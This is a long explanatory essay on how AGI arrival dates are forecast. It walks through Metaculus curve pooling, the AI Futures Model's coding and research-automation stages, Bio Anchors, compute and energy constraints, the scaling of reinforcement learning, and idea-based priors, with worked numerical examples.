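### Pooling curves on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus draw their own curves by moving sliders that set the centre and width of a bell-shaped curve. They can blend several of these for a more complicated shape, and can leave some probability beyond the last date on the chart.

Metaculus keeps each person's latest curve and takes a weighted average of the probabilities at each date. According to its FAQ, if the curves are numbered from oldest to newest, the nth has a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasters, roughly the number on the question about the first general AI system, the 60 most recent curves have about half the total weight. The pooled date can therefore shift after news even if most people never update their curves. But a sudden move may reflect only a few dozen active users, and people who update in response to news may think differently from those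 who don't.

Averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging median dates. Suppose two forecasters make log-normal forecasts, at the end of 2026, of when AGI will arrive. Anna's median is the end of 2030, with σ = 0.8. Ben's median is the end of 2050, with σ = 1. The average of their medians is the end of 2040.

| AGI by the end of | Anna | Ben | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
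| 2030 | 50% | 4% | 27% |
| 2035 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 2040 | 94% | 30% | 62% |
| 2050 | 99% | 50% | 74% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% in late 2035, about five years before the average of the medians. Anna has more influence on the pooled median because she puts most of her probability into a few years, while Ben spreads his over decades. AI Impacts and Metaculus average probabilities, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median panelist's answer, so their dates could differ even if their forecasters held the same beliefs and dated the same milestone.

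If a question resolves, Metaculus scores forecasters on the logarithm of the probability density they had put on the actual date. If AGI arrived at the end of 2030, Anna's density on that date would be 6.2 times Ben's, so she would score ln 6.2 = 1.8 points more before any rescaling. If it arrived at the end of 2040, Ben's density would be 2.4 times hers and he would score 0.9 points more. Metaculus uses logarithms because they give forecasters the highest expected score for submitting the curve they believe. The site also compares each forecaster with the others and counts how long each forecast stood, so an early correct forecast scores more than a last-minute one.

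Scoring gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be accurate on a question that may stay open for decades. Nobody gets a final score for their curve until AGI arrives, and a good record on other questions shows only that a forecaster is good at questions that resolve sooner.

### Simulating AI research

The AI Futures Model produces its curve from assumptions about how AI research works. Its central quantity is effective compute: the computation used to train an AI, multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. The AI Futures Project projects how fast a leading company's computing power and research staff will grow, allowing for limits on chips, energy and investment. The model then calculates how quickly the research improves algorithms. It has three stages:

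- **Coding.** AI does a growing share of the coding, which speeds up research and so raises effective compute faster. When effective compute reaches a required level, an Automated Coder exists.
- **Research taste.** The wait for a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how good the AI's research taste is by then and how quickly it improves. It also depends on how much fast coding helps when experiments still have to wait for computing power.
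- **Feedback.** AI researchers now improve their own successors. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find.

The third stage depends on a ratio, b, the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes a year and b is 0.7, the next takes 0.7 years and the one after that 0.49. The total time for any number of doublings is always less than 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years, so progress explodes until it approaches the limits of intelligence. If b is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's inputs, b had a median of 1.2 when only research taste was improving. It was below 1 in 38% of simulations. Progress could continue in the other 62% because the company kept adding computing power.

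Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain input from a range chosen by the forecaster, then calculates when each milestone arrives. If a quarter of the simulations have produced an Automated Coder by some date, the curve is at 25% on that date. Some draws are linked, so an AI that gets better at coding quickly will usually also develop research taste quickly. As a result, 17% of all simulations had a b of 0.7 or less, compared with about 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027.

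The group says that only some of its inputs rest on data and the others are guesses. The width of the curve therefore mostly reflects how unsure the forecaster is about the inputs. It can't show whether the equations are right, which can matter more. An earlier version assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the rate of algorithmic progress, with no diminishing returns, and ignored the computing power that experiments need. The December 2025 version put full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the modelling.

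### How long a task must an Automated Coder manage?

The forecaster has to choose how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The group originally based this choice on METR's time horizons, extending the trend and guessing what horizon an AI would need to replace a coding staff. In early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his guess for that horizon from three years to one year, but he has also wondered whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed.

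How much this guess matters depends on whether the trend is exponential, with every doubling taking equally long, or superexponential, with each one shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months

The table uses this formula for an AI that starts with a horizon of three hours and takes four months over its first doubling. It counts a year as 2,000 working hours. (The real model applies the curvature to effective compute and not to calendar time, so these are only illustrations.)

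| Horizon required | Doublings equally long | Each 10% shorter | Each 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 23 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| 1 year | 38 months | 25 months | 18 months |
| 100 years | 64 months | 33 months | 19 months |

If every doubling takes the same time, reaching a 100-year horizon takes nearly three and a half years longer than reaching a one-month horizon. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the difference is only about five months, because the horizon becomes infinite after 20 months. The curvature had a similarly large effect in the real model. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that changing his superexponential trend to an exponential one, with his other inputs fixed, delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

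The case for a superexponential trend is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential trend never reaches. But this doesn't show that growth is already superexponential. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, yet so have scores on other benchmarks that nobody expects to be superexponential. Kokotajlo thought a more likely cause was that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep scaling it at that pace once it uses most of their training computation, so if he is right, the trend should slow again.

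Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, and blames the gap partly on a preference for tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. OpenAI's horizon on its own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The delay depends heavily on whether real-world horizons are only shorter or also grow more slowly. If they are always ten times shorter, catching up takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 extra months at four months each. If they double half as fast, every wait in the first column of the table doubles. A few months of data from one company can't settle the growth rate, and Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released comparably detailed data. But his evidence concerns the right kind of task, because an Automated Coder has to do the work done inside AI companies.

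The group itself says in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", including the unclear requirement and the disagreement about curvature. The update adds two other methods.

### Coding speed and revenue

The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If today's uplift is u, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, and the doubling time is d months, the wait is

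d × log₂( (U − 1) / (u − 1) ) months

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These imply a wait of 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
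| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The requirement matters much less here than in the time-horizon method with equal doublings. Today's uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4, which is probably too high.

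Employees' estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. The group lengthens this doubling time to about three and a half months because Anthropic's newest model was unusually far above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think progress is slower. If employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. If they exaggerated more as the tools improved, the estimated doubling time would be too short, and self-reports can't rule that out.

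A related input is how much AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, not just coding. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic in November 2026 was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues turned this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. But METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which would give an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 by the same calculation. Zvi warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the dates dramatically, so a range this wide could lead to large errors in the forecast.

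The third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. In an early version from December 2025, the AI Futures Project started from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and reached $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits that it doesn't know what revenue would correspond to AGI. At that growth rate, choosing $10 trillion instead would make the date about 20 months earlier. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but fast-growing technology sectors have always levelled off.

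In August 2026 each forecaster gave the three methods weights, and the model combined them. The methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. That is reasonable, since the methods use different data to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. But all three then use the same projections of computing power and research progress, so an error in those projections would affect all three dates.

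### From the model to a forecast

Finally, the forecaster adjusts the model's curve into an all-things-considered forecast. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because the model left out a possible shortage of training data. He allowed less for undiscovered mistakes than he had with the previous model, because the group had tested the new one better. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085.

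Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, and he had private information that pointed to earlier dates. But he thought his intuition was probably wrong where it conflicted with the model, and he wanted to be cautious. He kept the model's median and spread the probability more widely on both sides of it, which left a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

These adjustments, together with different inputs, can produce very different curves from one set of equations. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these all-things-considered dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible:

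| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the May 2028 date from his simple uplift calculation. The three forecasters' 10% dates are within five months of each other, but their 90% dates span 40 years. They agree that current trends could soon lead to an Automated Coder, but disagree about how long it might take if those trends fail.

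## Scale as the driver of progress

Most forecasts that AGI will arrive early are based on the growth in computing power. On the scaling view, an AI's capability rises with the computation and data that go into it. Enough effective compute would therefore produce AGI, and the date depends on how soon a company can pay for that much and get the chips. New ideas matter only because better algorithms get more capability from the same chips.

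Measured regularities called scaling laws support this view. Each tenfold increase in training computation has lowered a language model's prediction error by a roughly constant amount, and scores on many tests have risen as computation has grown. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models. GPT-2, from 2019, could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. GPT-4, with about 300,000 times more effective compute, beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. On current trends, a company could train a model with 300,000 times more effective compute than GPT-4 by around 2028.

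Scaling laws don't establish how much compute AGI requires, because no AGI exists to measure. Forecasters have to guess possible amounts and assign a probability to each.

### From compute to a date

Let R be the number of factors of ten of effective compute that AGI still requires at the end of 2026, and let G(t) be the number that companies add over the next t years. AGI arrives when G(t) reaches R, so the cumulative probability is

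F(t) = P( R ≤ G(t) )

The slope of this curve is the probability density of R at the level companies have reached, multiplied by the speed at which they add compute. If a forecaster thinks every value of R in some range is equally likely, the years when compute grows fastest get the most probability, because companies pass through more of those values in those years.

Suppose AGI requires R more factors of ten of effective compute, and R is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If better algorithms also triple what can be done with a given amount of compute each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or log₁₀ 15 = 1.18 factors of ten. Each year of growth at that rate then accounts for 1.18/12, or about 10%,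 of the total probability of reaching AGI.

Companies will have added 4.7 factors by the end of 2030, which gives a 39% chance that AGI has arrived by then. If growth then falls to 0.5 factors a year, each later year adds only about 4 percentage points to that chance, and the hazard rate halves from 14% in 2030 to 7% in 2031. The median requirement is 6 factors, and the remaining 1.3 take another 2.6 years, so the median arrival date is about mid-2033.

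Without the slowdown the median would be early 2032, only a year and a half sooner. The 75% date moves much more, from 2034 to 2039. The range of R matters at least as much as the slowdown:

| Range of R | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | Median if growth continues | Median if growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 78% | mid-2029 | mid-2029 |
| 0 to 12 | 39% | early 2032 | mid-2033 |
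| 0 to 24 | 20% | early 2037 | mid-2045 |

A forecaster puts more probability on periods of fast growth only when they know this little about R. Someone convinced that R lies between 6 and 8 would put all the probability between mid-2033 and mid-2037, when growth is slow.

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits, did a more detailed version of this calculation. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. Cotra estimated how much AGI would take by averaging several guesses from biology, weighted by how plausible she found them. Some started from the computation in a human brain and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another was the estimated computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history,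 10⁴⁵ FLOP. She then projected spending, chip prices and algorithms forward until the available effective compute met the requirement, which gave a median date in the early 2050s.

Much of this has held up. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Progress since 2020 has mostly come from more effective compute, as she assumed. The stranger anchors barely distorted her result, since the high and low ones cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, gives nearly the same result.

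According to the post-mortem, Cotra's date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later estimated about 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to project that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

Cotra's main source was a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The requirement had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this figure because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at an AGI that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was easy. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third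 of the gap between 30% and 200%, and her choice of source accounts for the rest. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

In a simplified calculation, effective compute growing at a constant 3.6-fold a year increases by 18.4 factors of ten between 2020 and 2053. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress raises growth to 8.3-fold a year, which gives the same increase by 2040. Correcting the other inputs as well gives 2038. John Crox, who checked the inputs against Epoch AI's data in 2025, got 2030 from Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model. That version accounts for AI speeding up AI research and had originally given 2043.

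People who call Bio Anchors twenty years too late are comparing it with today's forecasts, which could themselves be too early. Its mistake about algorithms doesn't depend on that comparison, because it concerns growth that has already happened. Cotra's model was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance of AGI by the median date in today's forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised it for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. If Cotra had used distributions for these inputs, the model would have given more probability to very early dates.

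### How long compute can keep growing

Part of the fivefold annual growth comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year, unless companies use more chips for each run.

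Leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. In the latest figures, from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of newly sold chips is growing only 2.5-fold.

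Money could become a constraint sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to borrow or use savings. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of that spending, quadrupling their compute each year would require the total to more than double annually. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029.

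AI companies might earn enough to justify that investment. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI revenue at around $100 billion a year and says it has more than tripled each year for over four years. Three more years of tripling would bring it to $2.7 trillion in late 2029. Investors would therefore have to commit the money before most of the revenue existed.

Chip factories are harder to expand than budgets. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, was able to increase their production quickly by using capacity that had mostly served mobile phones. AI chips now take around half of its most advanced capacity, so this approach can double production only once more. Further growth needs new factories and more lithography machines, which come from a single company, ASML. Even at full capacity, ASML may be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If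 chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, or 56% a year. If algorithms double in efficiency each year instead of tripling, the combined growth is the illustration's 0.5 factors of ten.

Forecasts of this kind can easily be based on the wrong component. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors that lithography machines help to make.

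Electricity supply could limit the growth of AI computing around 2030. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use 40%. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of running AI, though, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price to get power plants built. The remaining problem is the time it takes to build them.

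Longer lead times may slow the growth of compute even if no resource runs out. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next expansion have to wait longer each time. Together, these delays push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Growth in spending hasn't slowed so far. OpenAI's spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made this estimate and is now growing about threefold a year.

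Text for training may also run short. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that newer model designs might learn best from about 240 tokens (word fragments) for each of the model's adjustable parameters, up from the usual 20. On that basis, a very large model trained in 2026 would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contained about 240 trillion before filtering for quality. Companies can reuse text several times and have models generate more training material.

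### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems generates training material, because a program can pick out the model's correct answers. It also teaches the model to think usefully for much longer before it answers. From 2024, companies put a growing share of their compute into this training and into longer thinking, but the gains may be expensive to repeat.

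Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates how much computation reinforcement learning needs to improve a model, using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. On a maths competition, 100 times more computation for thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slower rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more computation to go from 20% to 80%. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computation for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Other researchers have found that matching the gain from such a step takes about 1,000 times more computation for thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more.

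But the early gains were cheap, because companies had spent so little on reinforcement learning. The table shows how a tenfold increase in that spending affects the total cost of training.

| Spending on reinforcement learning before the increase | Total training cost multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.09 |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.8 |
| Equal to pretraining | 5.5 |
| 10 times pretraining | 9.2 |

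The AI company xAI appeared to have used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training with its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Writing that October, Ord thought other companies weren't far behind and that growth in reinforcement learning compute would no longer be cheap after one more tenfold increase. Another millionfold increase would require five years of the world's entire electricity production. He was right about the proportions, as reinforcement learning now accounts for most training compute.

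Extra thinking has a different drawback, because a company pays for it every time somebody uses the model but pays for training only once. 80,000 Hours reported in January 2026 that longer thinking accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models. Companies could afford to go from no thinking to a minute of it, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give every question 100 minutes.

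Ord's numbers may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and that Ord read his slopes from only a few points. Better training methods can also more than double the slope. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, for example, one model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, another needed only 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

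Falling prices only partly answer Ord's argument, because they make existing AI capabilities cheaper, while AGI's date depends on when the best model gains new ones. But if the same savings applied to the most advanced models, a company could afford 100 times more reasoning for the same money after two to three years. Reinforcement learning also extends what models can do, beyond improving their scores on problems they sometimes solve. Older models failed almost every software task that would take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they ran, and newer ones can often do tasks that would take a person hours.

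A broader reply to Ord is that AI companies keep finding something new to scale. They moved from pretraining to training on human ratings, and then to reasoning and thinking time. 80,000 Hours counts a new driver every one or two years and expects at least one more by 2030. Progress didn't stall after Ord's essay. In August 2025, *Will we have AGI by 2030?* forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had nearly saturated the benchmark by September 2026. Older methods also kept producing gains. Anthropic's Mythos model came out well ahead of trend, and the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run.

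This is decent evidence that scaling will keep working for the next year or two. It's much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because companies made every one of these discoveries while their computing power and research staff were growing rapidly.

### The 2028–2032 window

80,000 Hours argues from these limits that the years from 2028 to 2032 will be decisive. The argument has four premises:

- Compute and research staff will keep growing at close to recent rates until at least 2028.
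- Neither can keep growing that fast much beyond 2030.
- Progress slows when they do, because finding better algorithms also takes researchers and computing power for experiments.
- AI can escape the slowdown only by earning enough to pay for its own expansion or by doing the research itself.

If all four hold, AI either reaches that level by about the end of the window or is much less likely to reach it in any given later year.

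A war over Taiwan, an economic crisis or strict regulation could end fast growth before 2028. The limit around 2030 could move later, because it partly reflects how much suppliers have invested so far. TSMC spent only $150 billion on new capacity over the last five years, and could spend far more if AI companies were earning trillions. Epoch AI adds that a slowdown wouldn't be a "wall", because even with flat spending, the stock of chips would grow for years and companies could keep training better models.

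How much progress would slow is also uncertain. 80,000 Hours estimates that two years' worth of progress would take three to five years if only compute growth slowed, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce slowed sharply too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and nobody can repeat that tenfold growth many times before running out of talented people.

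Even a sharp slowdown in scaling wouldn't make AGI likely by 2032. In the illustration, 61% of the probability falls after 2030, because there are many slow years and only four fast ones. The fast years decide the forecast only for someone who already thinks the remaining requirement is small. Assuming no major pause, 80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a slower route that reaches it before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

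More compute might also fail to produce the abilities that AI still lacks. Success on long, poorly defined projects can't be checked quickly, so reinforcement learning may not work well on them. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, overall output rises only 1.8-fold. For the remaining half, R could be far larger than the illustration allows, or no amount of compute might be enough with current methods. 80,000 Hours considers this the best case against AGI by 2030, but replies that AI is also improving quickly on messier tasks, although from a lower starting point.

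Better algorithms may depend less on compute than the argument assumes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues there is a good chance that AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. In that case, slow chip growth in the 2030s would matter much less, provided AI could already do most of the research by then.

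## Ideas as the driver of progress

The main alternative to the scaling view is that today's methods lack something AGI needs, and that more computation won't supply it. If so, R, the effective compute that AGI still requires, has no finite value until somebody has the right idea, and a company could exceed every plausible level of compute without reaching AGI.

The gap people mention most often is continual learning. A language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends. The model can use the text it is given, but it keeps nothing from one job to the next unless somebody saves notes for it. A new employee, by contrast, is often little use in the first week but very useful after six months, mostly because of what they learned in between.

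### Who thinks ideas are missing

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He complained mainly that models generalise much worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, though the models have had even more practice. A student who does well after only 100 hours, he said, probably has the better career. He expected a machine that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

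Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can lead to human-level AI. He argues that a system needs a model of the world that lets it plan and predict the results of its actions, and that learning to predict text doesn't provide one. In October 2024 he thought human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and could take much longer.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he gives little credit for skill at familiar tasks. In August 2025 he said he had cut his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five, because reasoning models had begun to adapt to problems they hadn't seen. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel two months later that AGI was about a decade away. He listed continual learning among several problems he considered solvable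 but hard.

Hassabis also thinks AGI probably still needs new ideas. In December 2025 he said that Google DeepMind splits its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and that he would bet on AGI needing both. Yet he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

These five people agree that scaling alone probably won't be enough, but their dates for AGI still range from 2028 to the 2040s. A missing idea delays AGI only until someone finds it, and many well-funded people are looking. Suppose researchers look for all the missing ideas at once and have a 25% chance each year of finding each one. If AGI needs one idea, they have a 76% chance of finding it within five years. If it needs two, they have a 58% chance of finding both in that time, and if it needs five, a 26% chance of finding all five. Saying that AGI needs new ideas is therefore not enough to forecast a date, which also depends on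 how many ideas are missing and how hard they are to find.

Scaling may also produce an ability that seemed to need a new idea. Chollet's revision is partly an example. Reinforcement learning was an old method, but it produced strong reasoning only once companies could apply it to very capable pretrained models.

### A forecast from failed attempts

Insights, unlike scaling, give forecasters no trend to extrapolate, so one approach is to ask how often comparable research efforts succeed. Tom Davidson does this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI.

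The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. If n attempts have failed and none has succeeded, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance. With no attempts yet, that chance is 50%, which is absurd for AGI in 1957. Davidson instead chooses a first-trial probability, p, by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals, transformative technologies and famous mathematical conjectures. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

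1 / (1/p + n)

If each year is one trial and p is 1/300, then after 70 years without AGI up to the end of 2026, the chance of it arriving in 2027 is 1/370, or 0.27%. That is only slightly below the original 0.33%, because someone who started at 1/300 would have given AGI only a 19% chance of arriving in those 70 years.

The chance of success within k more yearly trials is k / (369 + k), which is 2.6% for ten years and 50% for 369 years.

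But ideas come from people's work, and far more people work on AI now than in 1957. Suppose research effort has grown 10% a year since then and will keep growing at that rate. If one trial is a seventieth of all the effort so far, and p is still 1/300, there have still been 70 failed trials. But 2027 contains about seven trials, because a year of effort at today's level is about a tenth of all earlier effort. The chance for 2027 is therefore 7 / (369 + 7), or 1.9%.

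| | Each year is a trial | Trials measure effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI in 2027 | 0.27% | 1.9% |
| Chance by the end of 2036 | 2.6% | 23% |
| Median date | 2395 | 2046 |

The hazard rate also rises or falls depending on how trials are defined. If each year counts as one trial, the rate falls slowly as failures accumulate. If trials are counted by research effort, it rises from 1.9% in 2027 to 3.4% in 2036, because each year contains more trials than the last. It would begin to fall if the research workforce stopped growing after 2036.

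The choice of p matters about as much as the choice of trial. With effort as the measure, p = 1/100 gives a 4% chance for 2027 and p = 1/1,000 gives 0.65%. Davidson weighed several kinds of trial, including growth in computing power, and in 2021 estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

These figures are not a complete forecast, because the person in isolation has never seen a language model. They are more useful for estimating the chance of AGI if scaling turns out not to be enough. A forecaster might think it 50% likely that scaling is enough and, in that case, accept the earlier illustration's 39% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If ideas are missing, the effort-based calculation gives 8% by the same date. The combined chance is about 24%. Most of the early probability comes from scaling, while the search for ideas adds a low, long-lasting chance that isn't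 concentrated in any particular period.

### Ideas that work only at scale

Effective compute already includes ideas, since better algorithms raise it. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations of models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They also found that growth in computing power had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

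In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these figures reflect a steady stream of ideas that reduces the compute needed to train every model. They started from an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, then removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each had added. Together these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature added less than another tenfold, for a total under 100-fold.

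Most of the rest came from innovations that are worth more in larger models. In experiments with models of different sizes, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, improved faster with compute than the older LSTM design. Extrapolating these results to large models accounts for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

A simplified formula shows how one idea can account for so much. Suppose the old design's error falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is training compute, and the new design's falls in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a. The compute the old design needs to match the new one, divided by what the new one uses, is then proportional to

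C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 25% larger than a, this is C^0.25. When compute grows by a factor of 10^8, the idea becomes 100 times more valuable, although nobody has improved it. Someone measuring algorithmic progress would see a series of gains that all came from using the same idea with more compute.

This makes it hard to separate a forecast based on scale from one based on ideas. If chip growth slows, algorithmic progress will probably slow too, even if researchers remain as inventive. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year while compute grows fivefold, and part of that efficiency gain follows the C^0.25 rule. If compute growth falls to 1.56-fold a year, the annual efficiency gain falls to about 2.2-fold. Slower growth also leaves less compute for testing new ideas. A small laboratory could discard a very good idea because it doesn't improve small models.

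Recent progress also mixes the two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which combined a new method with a large increase in spending on reinforcement learning. AI companies may provide better data on algorithms. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its pretraining perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) had improved over time, and asked other companies to publish theirs.

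### AI that helps to find the ideas

AI could increase the effort that goes into finding ideas far more than companies could by hiring. There is already evidence of this in mathematics. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's Claude model, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI research is a less favourable case, because testing an idea usually means training a model.

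The best outside evidence on AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 people and studying benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

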